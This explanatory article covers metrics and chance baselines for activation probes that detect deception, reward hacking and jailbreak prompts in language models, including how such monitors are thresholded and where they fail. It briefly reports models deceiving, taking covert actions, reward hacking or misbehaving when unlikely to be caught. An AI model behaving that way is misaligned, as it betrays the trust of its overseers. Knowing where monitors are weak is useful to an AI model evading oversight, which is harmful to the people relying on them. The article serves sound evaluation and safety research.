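# Metrics and Chance Baselines for Probes of Language Models When Classes Are Unequal

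## What is a probe, and why are its classes so often unequal in size?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from the internal activations of a language model. Researchers have trained probes to separate honest replies from deceptive ones, identify requests for help with a cyberattack, and detect when a model is cheating on a task. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* traces the method to earlier studies, from 2015, that tested whether word representations encoded grammatical properties.

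In safety work the two classes are rarely equal in size. Honest replies far outnumber deceptive ones, and the ratio changes from one dataset to the next. That makes scores hard to interpret. If 95 replies in 100 are honest, a program that always answers "honest" is right 95% of the time, so a probe with 95% accuracy may be unable to tell honest replies from deceptive ones.

### From activations to a flag

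A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activations as rich in information about the model's computations but opaque to a human reader.

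The usual way to get something legible out of them is the one that Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, treat as the baseline: take a labelled dataset, pick a layer, and train a logistic regression on that layer's activations. The result is a linear probe. It has one weight for each number in the list, and its score is the weighted sum plus a constant, the intercept:

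s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score s to a number between 0 and 1, and the probe flags the case if that number is above a threshold. Suppose there were only two activations, 0.9 and 0.3, with weights 2 and −1 and an intercept of −1. The score is 1.8 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.5, which the function converts to 0.62. The probe would flag this case with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 0.7.

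Training sets the weights and intercept together by penalising confident wrong answers on the labelled examples, and someone chooses the threshold afterwards. The weights alone determine how the probe ranks cases from least to most suspicious. The intercept and threshold only set the point in that ranking where flagging starts, and lowering one has the same effect as raising the other. When most training replies are honest, training normally lowers the intercept, which can put that point in the wrong place if the class shares change (label shift).

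A probe has to give a single score to a reply of many tokens. The simplest linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages the weighted sums over all tokens. The paper's better probes are small neural networks that give some tokens more weight than others, or take the highest-scoring stretch of text. All of these probes need little extra compute, since the language model computes its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that they use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a second language model reading the same prompts, with comparable error rates.

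In many deception datasets, researchers instruct the model to be honest in some cases and deceptive in others, and label each case by its instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often that label agrees with the label people care about, which is whether the model lied. When the two instructions are equally common, the agreement is ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive], where each d is the rate of lying under that instruction. If a model lies in 5% of cases under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one (invented figures), the labels agree only 77.5% of the time. In a control experiment, probes were applied to activations over inserted text that stated no answer, where the lying label never varied. They still told the two instructions apart, which shows that they were detecting the instruction.

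### Two claims that people rest on the same score

The positive class is the class a probe is meant to detect, here usually deceptive or harmful cases. Once a probe separates it from the negative class, people draw two rather different conclusions. One is that the model encodes the property, meaning that its activations carry information about honesty, say, in a form a simple classifier can extract. The other is that a monitor using the probe would catch the behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) makes both claims in its full title, which goes on "and we can catch them at scale". (Reward hacking is earning the reward for a task without doing what the task was for.)

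To support the claim that a model encodes a property, a probe's score needs a baseline for comparison. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Probes can extract a lot of information even from networks with randomised weights, so a high score alone is weak evidence that a model has learned the property. Nor does it establish that the model uses the information. *Caught in the Act* (2025) trained deception probes on six models and added a kind of check that is now common. It removed the direction the probe found, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process to count how many directions separate the labels. This is more informative than accuracy alone, though each new direction could still track something that merely correlates with deception.

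The monitoring claim requires a threshold and a tolerable number of false alarms. *Telling FIBS* (2026) set the threshold to flag 1% of negative cases and found that the best probe on each agent flagged more of the steps taken after misbehaviour began than a monitor running on the language model Kimi K3 did. The gap was largest with the model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, at 25 to 28 percentage points. Companies already rely on probes for monitoring. Google DeepMind used the findings of Kramár and colleagues when it deployed misuse probes on Gemini, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "layer 0" of its internal monitoring, before a reviewing model and an investigative agent.

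A probe can provide good evidence that a model encodes a property and still be a poor monitor for it. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on recorded runs of a Gemini agent. Its AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, was nearly perfect at 0.979. Yet with a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9% of the runs with falsification. With a threshold that flagged 2%, it caught 56.8%. The activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of the Gemini runs, so anything the probe shows about encoding applies to GLM rather than Gemini.

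*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) expands the distinction into three levels of claim. The first, "representation accessibility", requires a probe to rank unseen cases well. The second, "restricted predictive value", also requires it to improve on a competitive classifier limited to information observable at the same moment. The third, "alarm-policy validity", requires, among other things, a threshold fixed on independent data, a measured false-alarm rate and enough positive cases to test on. Of the four settings Gao examined, two reached the second level, two reached only the first, and none reached the third.

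### Where the imbalance comes from

The imbalance mostly reflects how often each class occurs in the world. Prevalence is the share of cases, in a dataset or in real use, that belong to the positive class, and it is low for serious misbehaviour. The think tank AEI, drawing on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, reports deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from the model o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. Safety training can make such figures much lower. The Decoder reports that covert actions in test environments fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 after training against them, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The same test scenarios would therefore yield about thirty times as many positive cases from o3 before this training as after it.

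Positive cases can be even rarer in real use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations, or fewer than one in ten thousand runs, triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the system. No real conversation triggered the highest-level alert. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the true prevalence could be higher.

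Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, give two reasons why a developer might have only a handful of misaligned examples. Training may have worked, or the model may misbehave only rarely or only when it is unlikely to be caught. The count is small in both cases, but in the second, the examples the developer found may differ from those it missed.

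Classes can also be unequal when researchers label a model's replies as true or false, because the class sizes depend on how often the model is right. A model that answers 85% of questions correctly produces 85 true replies for every 15 false ones, and a more accurate model produces an even more uneven split.

Filtering can also make classes unequal. A probe for dishonesty should not flag plain ignorance, so researchers often keep only the cases where the model can give the right answer. In their spam experiment, Tyagi and Heimersheim asked the model whether each email was spam. They kept a spam email only if the model favoured "Yes", and a legitimate email only if it favoured "No". Such a filter can remove more of one class than the other. Suppose a dataset starts with 500 of each, and the model recognises 60% of the spam and 95% of the legitimate mail. This leaves 300 spam and 475 legitimate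 emails, so the prevalence of spam falls from 50% to 39%. The filter also removes the emails the model found hardest, so the remaining ones may be easier for the probe too.

Selection can also raise prevalence. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search for unknown failures that starts from how users respond to the model. Such a search is useful to the extent that it finds more failures than a random sample would, so its results are a bad guide to how common failures are.

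### Four sets of cases, each with its own prevalence

A probe meets cases at four stages. The training set determines its weights and intercept. A second set, often called the validation set, serves to choose the threshold. The test set supplies the scores that get published. After that comes real use, where nobody has labels for most cases. The class shares can differ at every stage, and in the work of Kramár and colleagues on cyberattack prompts they differ a lot:

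| Stage | Benign prompts | Attacks | Prevalence of attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training | 1,206 | 1,969 | 62% |
| Choosing the threshold | 8,283 | 483 | 5.5% |
| Test | 33,944 | 20,495 | 38% |
| Real use | – | – | very low |

The counts leave out the hard negatives, which are harmless security questions that closely resemble attacks. The percentages don't estimate the share of Gemini users who are attackers. Of the 20,495 test attacks, 17,108 came from applying a list of known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) to harmful prompts from another part of the test set, so a longer list would have raised the prevalence.

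Kramár and colleagues deal with this by computing error rates separately for each kind of prompt and then weighting them, so the score doesn't depend on how many prompts of each kind there are. They weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They explain this by saying that "true negatives are very rare", but they must mean positives, since the weights make sense only if attacks are rare.

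Class proportions can deliberately differ between training and testing. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on 1,750 negative examples and as few as one to ten positive ones, then tested them on an even split. Using all the negatives, rather than only as many as there were positives, raised the AUROC of their five best probes by an average of 0.045. On an honesty benchmark, with 340 negatives, the gain was 0.055. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage nearly disappeared. Discarding negatives to balance the training set can therefore make a probe worse.

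### The four counts

Take a test set of 1,000 replies, of which 900 are honest and 100 deceptive. The prevalence is 0.10. A probe flags 80 of the deceptive replies and 90 of the honest ones. Every reply then falls into one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deceptive | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Honest | 90 false positives | 810 true negatives | 900 |
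| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of positive cases that the probe flags, here 80/100 = 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it flags, here 90/900 = 0.10. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 80/170 = 0.47. More than half of the flagged replies are honest, even though the probe flags only one honest reply in ten, because honest replies outnumber deceptive ones nine to one.

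The true and false positive rates each stay within one row of the table. Precision takes in both rows, so it depends on how large they are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) writes the dependence out, with π for prevalence, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Here the precision is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 0.47 again. On 500 honest and 500 deceptive replies of the same kinds, the same probe would flag 50 honest and 400 deceptive replies, for a precision of 0.89.

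The same formula can be used to work out a figure that a paper leaves out. AEI gives a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% for OpenAI's monitor of GPT-5's written reasoning, but doesn't give a false positive rate. If OpenAI measured those figures at a prevalence of 2.1%, the monitor wrongly flagged about 0.4% of harmless responses. The same precision and recall on an evenly split test set would mean it wrongly flagged about 20% of them.

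## What score can a probe get without knowing anything?

The probe in the 1,000-reply example catches 80 of the 100 deceptive replies and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 honest ones, so it classifies 890 replies correctly, an accuracy of 0.89. A guesser that labels every reply honest, without looking at any of them, catches no deceptive replies but classifies all 900 honest ones correctly, so its accuracy is higher, at 0.90.

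The guesser's 0.90 is a no-information score, which is what a guesser gets if it has the class shares but never sees the cases. Other metrics have no-information scores too, and many are well above zero. In *The Dutch Draw*, van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) ask what an F1 of 0.8 on a test set means without a baseline to compare it with. It may mean nothing, because a guesser can sometimes get the same score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If two thirds of the cases are positive, a guesser that labels every case positive has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of exactly 0.8.

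### Eight scores from the same four counts

TP, FN, FP and TN are the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, and N is their sum. As before, π is the prevalence, which is 0.10 here.

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the probe classifies correctly. F1 for the deceptive class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It stays close to the lower of the two, so high recall can't make up for very low precision. The formula doesn't include true negatives (TN). The honest class has its own F1, with TN in place of TP.

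Weighted F1 and macro F1 both average the F1 scores of the two classes, but weighted F1 weights each class by its share of the test set, while macro F1 weights them equally. Balanced accuracy averages the share of deceptive replies that the probe classifies correctly and the same share for honest replies.

Cohen's kappa, originally a measure of agreement between two annotators, compares the probe's accuracy with c, the accuracy it would have if it flagged the same number of replies at random. Here the probe flags 17% of replies, so c = 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 0.764. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between flags and labels, both written as zeros and ones.

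| Metric | Formula | Probe | Always "honest" |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| F1, deceptive class | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.59 | 0 |
| F1, honest class | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Weighted F1 | π × F1(deceptive) + (1 − π) × F1(honest) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Macro F1 | ½ [F1(deceptive) + F1(honest)] | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ [TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP)] | 0.85 | 0.50 |
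| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − c) / (1 − c) | 0.53 | 0 |
| MCC | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.56 | undefined |

The last entry is undefined because the guesser flags nothing, so the formula divides zero by zero. A guesser that flags some replies at random has an average MCC of zero.

Two of these names are ambiguous. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) uses "micro F1" for the F1 computed from the pooled counts of all classes, which equals accuracy and is 0.89 for the probe. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the F1 of the positive class, which is 0.59.

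"Macro F1" also has two formulas. The one in the table averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other averages precision and recall separately across the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues, 2025) gives only the second. The difference is small for the example probe (0.76 against 0.78), but a probe that flags 10 of the 100 deceptive replies and no honest ones scores 0.57 by the first formula and 0.70 by the second. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) recommends the first because the second can score heavily biased classifiers too highly, especially on imbalanced data.

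### Why accuracy hides a useful probe

Start from the guesser that labels everything honest and add the probe's flags one at a time. A flag on a deceptive reply corrects a mistake, and a flag on an honest reply creates one. So the probe's accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − π) + (TP − FP) / N

The probe beats the guesser only if TP is larger than FP, that is, if more than half of its flags are correct. The example probe has a precision of 0.47, so it narrowly fails to beat the guesser.

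The probe is slightly less accurate than always guessing "honest", yet it makes the search for deceptive replies almost five times as productive. The 170 replies it flags include 80 deceptive ones, whereas 170 replies picked at random would contain about 17. Beating the guesser's accuracy also gets harder as deception gets rarer. At a prevalence of 1%, a probe that catches 80% of deceptive replies must wrongly flag fewer than about 0.8% of honest ones to do so.

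Part of the problem is the threshold. Every metric in the table measures the probe's performance at one threshold. A higher threshold might raise precision above 0.5 and accuracy above 0.90 without changing how the probe ranks replies. AUROC measures only that ranking, so it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

### How weighted F1 makes a small gain look large

Weighted F1 puts the probe ahead of the guesser, 0.90 to 0.85, but papers usually report the 0.90 without the 0.85. A reader who assumes that guessing scores 0.5 will think the probe beats guessing by 0.40, when it does so by only 0.05.

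Almost all of the probe's 0.902 comes from the honest class, with honest replies contributing 0.843 and deceptive ones 0.059. The guesser gets 0.853 from the honest replies alone. It has the better F1 on that class because it never raises a false alarm. Catching 80 lies out of 100 adds 0.059 to the probe's score and its false alarms take away 0.010, a net gain of 0.049 over what the guesser gets without detecting any lies.

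This makes it easy to overrate or underrate a probe based on the metric. The example probe's gain of 0.05 over the guesser is about a third of the 0.15 that a perfect probe could have gained, even though it looks negligible.

### The no-information score of weighted F1

The guesser's score depends only on the class shares, so anyone who knows them can work it out. Let p be the share of the larger class. A guesser that always picks that class finds every member of it, for a recall of 1, and is right a fraction p of the time, for a precision of p. Its F1 on the larger class is therefore 2p/(1 + p). Its F1 on the smaller class is zero. Weighting the first number by p gives

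constant guessing: weighted F1 = 2p² / (1 + p)

A guesser can also pick labels at random, using each class as often as it occurs. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, derive the score for this case. If a class makes up a fraction a of the data, then a fraction a of the guesses for that class are right, and those guesses find a fraction a of its members. Precision, recall and F1 for the class all equal a. Weighting each class's F1 by its share gives the sum of the squared shares, which for two classes is

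proportional guessing: weighted F1 = p² + (1 − p)²

Sharma and colleagues also simulated random labels, and the simulated scores closely matched the formula.

| Share of the larger class | Constant guessing | Proportional guessing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.520 |
| 0.70 | 0.576 | 0.580 |
| 0.80 | 0.711 | 0.680 |
| 0.90 | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| 0.95 | 0.926 | 0.905 |

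Setting the two formulas equal gives (p − 1)(2p² − 1) = 0, so they cross at p = 1/√2, or about 0.71. Proportional guessing scores higher when the classes are closer to even than that, and constant guessing scores higher when they are more unequal. On a 90/10 split, constant guessing gets a weighted F1 of 0.85. A paper that reports 0.85 for a probe on that split has only matched this baseline, but the result would look better than chance if compared only with proportional guessing, which scores 0.82.

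To find the best score a guesser can expect, Van de Bijl and colleagues consider every guesser that flags a random fraction of the cases, and choose the fraction with the highest expected score. They call the result the Dutch Draw baseline. For most metrics, the best choice is to flag everything or nothing, or very nearly so. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that no method that ignores its inputs can beat this baseline, provided the metric doesn't depend on the order of the cases.

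The original paper doesn't cover weighted F1, but the same search is easy to do for it. At p = 0.7, the best guesser gives the larger class's label to about 86% of cases and scores 0.598, compared with 0.576 and 0.580 in the table. Once p passes about 0.83, constant guessing scores highest. The higher of the two columns is good enough for most purposes, because the best guesser never beats it by more than 0.02.

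The other metrics are simpler:

- For the F1 of the positive class, the best guesser flags everything and scores 2π/(1 + π). That is 0.18 at a prevalence of 10%, but 0.67 on an evenly split test set.
- For macro F1, constant guessing scores p/(1 + p), which is always below 0.5 if both classes are present. Proportional guessing scores 0.5 whatever the shares, and Opitz shows that with two classes no random guesser has a higher expected score.
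- For balanced accuracy, every guesser scores 0.5. One that flags a random fraction q of replies catches a fraction q of the deceptive ones and clears a fraction 1 − q of the honest ones, and the average of the two is always a half.
- For kappa, every guesser scores zero on average.

### Does weighted F1 adjust for imbalance?

People often choose weighted F1 because their classes are unequal. This reasoning may come from the documentation for *f1_score* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, where the "weighted" option "alters 'macro' to account for label imbalance". *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024) goes further, claiming that the weights keep performance on the majority class from influencing the score too much.

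Weighting F1 by class size increases the influence of the larger class. Macro F1 gives the honest class half the weight, and weighted F1 gives it 90%. The documentation is right only in that the formula uses class sizes.

A direct test is to hold the probe fixed and change only the prevalence of deceptive replies. The probe below flags 80% of deceptive replies and 10% of honest ones at every prevalence.

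| | 50% deceptive | 10% deceptive | 2% deceptive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weighted F1, probe | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Weighted F1, always "honest" | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Macro F1, probe | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 of deceptive class, probe | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Cohen's kappa, probe | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| MCC, probe | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Balanced accuracy, probe | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Weighted F1 doesn't adjust for imbalance. The probe's score, in the first row, rises as deception gets rarer, but the guesser's score rises faster and is higher than the probe's at 2% deception. Someone who compared the three test sets by the first row alone would conclude that the probe works best on the 2% set, even though the guesser scores higher there.

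*Why only Micro-F1?* (2022) describes weighted F1 as similar to micro F1, and Opitz compares it with accuracy and finds no clear reason to prefer it. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025) reports macro F1 because the majority class can dominate weighted F1. *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), which sorts survey answers into 22 unequal categories, also uses macro F1 as its main score and puts weighted F1 in an appendix.

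Opitz also points out that weighted F1 can fall when the classifier gets one more case right, which a sensible metric shouldn't do. In the running example, adding one deceptive reply to the 1,000 and having the probe catch it lowers weighted F1 by about seven millionths. The new reply slightly raises the F1 of the deceptive class, but it also shifts weight towards that class, which has the lower F1. The drop is too small to matter here, but it shows that weighted F1 doesn't simply count correct answers.

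Habit probably explains much of the metric's use. Opitz looked at 42 overview papers from SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, and found that nearly three quarters gave no argument for their metric or just appealed to standard practice.

### Correcting a score for what guessing would achieve

Sharma and colleagues propose a correction borrowed from kappa. It subtracts the no-information score and divides by the largest gain that was possible:

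corrected F1 = (F1 − F1_random) / (1 − F1_random)

After correction for chance, a score of 0 means chance performance and 1 means perfect performance. Researchers applied this correction to classifiers that detect cognitive distortions, which are habits of biased thinking, in messages people had written to therapists. They removed messages that a language model had labelled inconsistently, and because these differed between models and settings, they ended up with several versions of the dataset. With human labels, a classifier that only had to detect whether any distortion was present had a weighted F1 of 0.813 on one version and 0.768 on another. The corrected scores were 0.475 and 0.515, which reversed the order. These figures imply chance scores of about 0.64 and 0.52, so the first uncorrected score was higher because the classes in that version were more unequal.

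Sharma and colleagues base F1_random on proportional guessing, which is a weak baseline when one class is large, because always guessing that class scores higher. In the 1,000-reply example, the probe gets (0.902 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.46, but a guesser that always answers "honest" gets 0.18, on a scale where zero is supposed to mean chance. With constant guessing as the baseline, the guesser drops to zero and the probe to 0.34. Constant guessing is the safer baseline for probes tested on rare behaviour.

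Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, instead use a baseline that depends on how often the model predicts each label. For each label, they multiply the share of cases to which the model assigns it by the label's true share, then add up the products. The result is the accuracy expected if the model assigned labels at the same rates but independently of its input, which is the same quantity as c in Cohen's kappa.

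How capable a model looks depends on the baseline. In their tests of emotion recognition, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 named the right emotion for 36.0% of audio clips of sarcastic speech, where words and tone conflict. That is 26 points above the 10.0% expected from picking emotions uniformly at random, but only five points above the 31.0% baseline matched to the model's own answers. Always naming the most common emotion would score 39.0%, three points more than the model.

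Comparing a probe with the matched baseline shows whether its output depends on the input at all. The example probe's accuracy is 0.89, well above its matched baseline of 0.764, so its flags clearly carry information about deception. Comparing the probe with the best guesser shows whether using the flags improves the score over not having them, and on accuracy it doesn't. Chen and colleagues blur this distinction when they call proportional guessing the optimal random baseline. For accuracy on the 90/10 split, proportional guessing scores 0.82 and constant guessing scores 0.90.

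### Recalculating F1 at a reference prevalence

A third remedy leaves guessers aside and asks what F1 would have been on a test set with different class shares. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, pick a reference prevalence π₀ and rescale the false positives to match it:

calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + k·FP + FN), where k = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)]

With π₀ = 0.5, k is 1/9 in the example, so the 90 false positives count as 10 and F1 rises from 0.59 to 0.84, the probe's score on the evenly split test set above. With π₀ = 0.01, k is 11, so the 90 false positives count as 990 and F1 falls to 0.14. The calculation assumes that the mix of cases within each class stays the same, so that the probe's error rate on each class doesn't change.

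The older way to get such a figure was to discard positive or negative cases at random until the classes had the right shares, then average the results over many repetitions. Siblini and colleagues tried both methods on a set of credit card transactions, 0.17% of which were fraudulent, and the formula's result was very close to the average of 1,000 random draws.

Changing π₀ can produce almost any calibrated F1, so the choice needs a reason. Siblini and colleagues advise against setting π₀ to 0.5 by default. On four datasets with under 1% positives, calibrated scores with this setting ranked models more like AUROC than like the original scores. AUROC gives each false positive little weight when negatives are plentiful, so someone who chose F1 because false alarms matter would lose the emphasis they wanted.

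Recalculation also can't make up for a shortage of positive cases. Suppose the test set has only ten deceptive replies, and the probe would catch 80% of such replies in the long run. The probability that it catches seven, eight or nine of these ten is about three in four. The calibrated F1 at π₀ = 0.5 would then be 0.78, 0.84 or 0.90, respectively.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used calibrated F1 to score very small probes, each built on a single feature of a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of them active at once). They matched features to topic tags on the Stack Exchange forums, where some tags are far more common than others, and chose calibrated F1 to make scores comparable across tags. In a simulation with 10,000 data points, the score varied widely when only a few dozen were positive. They discarded every tag with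 fewer than 50 posts. They tuned both that cutoff and their π₀ of 0.001 on their own task, so 50 isn't a general minimum.

### The case for balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy needs none of these repairs because it gives every guesser 0.5 and does not change when the class shares change. Opitz tests a range of metrics against five properties, including these two. Of the common metrics, only balanced accuracy, also called macro recall, has all five.

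Collot and colleagues give a more practical argument. They want to choose a judge, meaning a person or language model that labels other models' replies, in order to compare how often those models misbehave. If a model misbehaves in a fraction x of its replies, the judge will report a fraction

y = TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x)

If two models' true rates differ by Δx, their reported rates differ by (TPR − FPR)·Δx. The factor TPR − FPR, called Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The example probe has a J of 0.70. If one model deceives in 5% of replies and another in 15%, the probe will report 13.5% and 20.5%. Both figures are too high, and they differ by 7 percentage points, which is 70% of the true difference. A probe with higher balanced accuracy would preserve more of the true difference.

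In one real case from Collot and colleagues, with 83 violations among 1,000 replies, judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge A had the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, but judge B had the higher accuracy, F1 and macro F1. A judge that never reported a violation would have had an accuracy of 0.917, higher than either. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that best ranked the models 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. But they drew each judge's true and false positive rates independently between 0 and 1, so half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how large the advantage would be among competent judges.

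They call A the correct choice, which it is for comparing models, but it might not be for a monitor. A catches 16 more violations than B but also raises 64 more false alarms, and whether the extra catches justify the extra false alarms depends on who has to read the alarms.

Averages can also hide a weak class. In a SemEval tweet sentiment contest scored by macro recall, one of the two joint winners correctly classified 87.8% of one class but 51.4% of another. A system that ranked fifth correctly classified between 64.0% and 69.8% of each of the three classes and had the highest accuracy of the leading systems. When positive cases are few, balanced accuracy is as unstable as calibrated F1. If the test set has ten deceptive replies, classifying one of them differently changes balanced accuracy by 0.05.

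Beddar-Wiesing and colleagues consider balanced accuracy unsuitable for extreme imbalance, but they say in one place that it overstates the minority class and in another that it under-represents it. They prefer MCC, which, like kappa, gives guessers a score of zero. But MCC and kappa both fell by more than half in the fixed-probe table while the probe's error rates stayed the same, so neither allows a fair comparison between datasets with different prevalence. Opitz shows that kappa, recalculated for equal class sizes, ranks classifiers exactly as balanced accuracy does.

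The more serious objection is that balanced accuracy always gives one percentage point of recall the same weight as one percentage point of false positive rate. At a prevalence of 10%, catching one more deceptive reply therefore offsets nine extra false alarms, and at 0.1% it offsets 999. *A Skew-Sensitive Evaluation Framework for Imbalanced Data Classification* (2020) reports cases where both accuracy and balanced accuracy score the worse classifier higher, and proposes letting users set the class weights.

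Kramár and colleagues similarly weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks for Gemini. Under that weighting, the example probe has a total error of 10 × 0.10 + 0.20 = 1.2, while a guesser that never flags anything has an error of 1.0. The probe is also less accurate than the guesser, because at a prevalence of 10% accuracy weights the false-alarm rate nine times as heavily as the miss rate. If the ten-to-one weighting is right, the probe isn't worth running at this threshold, despite its balanced accuracy of 0.85.

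## What changes when the classes have different shares in training and test data?

The no-information scores above depend only on the class shares of the test set. A probe's predictions also depend on the shares in its training set, because the fitted intercept reflects them. If the test shares differ, a probe can rank replies well and still classify many of them wrongly.

In the simplest case, called label shift, the class shares change but the distribution of cases within each class stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak. A classifier trained before the outbreak should diagnose the disease more readily during it, because more people have the disease, even though the symptoms are the same.

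Switching to another language model can be enough to change the class shares. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) had different models respond to prompts from two safety datasets and used a separate model to label the responses safe or unsafe. On BeaverTails, 1.0% of OLMo-3-7B's responses were labeled unsafe, compared with 4.8% of Gemma-3-12B's. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 9.0% and 11.8%. Two models' unsafe responses probably differ in kind as well as number, so real cases are rarely pure label shift.

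### The prior odds inside a probe's score

Training teaches a classifier what each class looks like and how common it is, and Google's *Datasets*, a guide for developers, warns that standard training conflates the two. In a logistic probe they are easy to separate. Write x for a reply's activations and π for the prevalence of deception in the training set. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the reply is deceptive:

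P(deceptive | x) / P(honest | x) = [p(x | deceptive) / p(x | honest)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor on the right is the evidence from the activations, meaning how much more often such activations occur in deceptive replies than in honest ones. The second is the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone looks at the activations. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The score s of a logistic probe is an estimate of the log odds on the left, so

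s = log evidence + log[π / (1 − π)]

Under label shift the evidence stays the same and only the last term is out of date. To correct the score for a new prevalence π′, subtract the old log prior odds and add the new ones:

s′ = s − log[π / (1 − π)] + log[π′ / (1 − π′)]

Suppose a probe is trained on data in which 10% of replies are deceptive, and it gives a reply a 0.25 probability of being deceptive, which is odds of 1 to 3. If half of the replies in the test data are deceptive, the prior odds rise from 1 to 9 in training to 1 to 1 in testing. The reply's odds should therefore be multiplied by nine, which makes them 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. This correction needs no retraining, and it doesn't change the ranking of replies because it multiplies every reply's odds by the same number.

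### A worked example

Suppose the activations reduce to a single number z. For honest replies z follows a normal distribution with mean 0, for deceptive replies one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the two densities is e^(2z − 2), so a probe fitted to plenty of data gives

s = 2z − 2 + log[π / (1 − π)]

The probe flags a reply when s is above 0, which means the probability of deception is above 0.5. With equal classes, the last term is zero and the threshold is z = 1. With 10% deceptive replies, the last term is log(1/9) = −2.20, which raises the threshold to z = 2.10.

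| Deceptive share in training | Threshold on z | Deceptive replies caught | Honest replies flagged | Accuracy at 50% deceptive | Accuracy at 10% | Accuracy at 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Best constant guess | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

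The probe trained on data with 10% deceptive replies has an accuracy of 0.93 on test data with the same share, but only 0.72 on a balanced test set, where it misses more than half of the deceptive replies. Its AUROC is 0.92 on both. Correcting the score for the balanced test set moves the threshold back to 1.00 and raises accuracy to 0.84, the highest that any threshold gives on that set.

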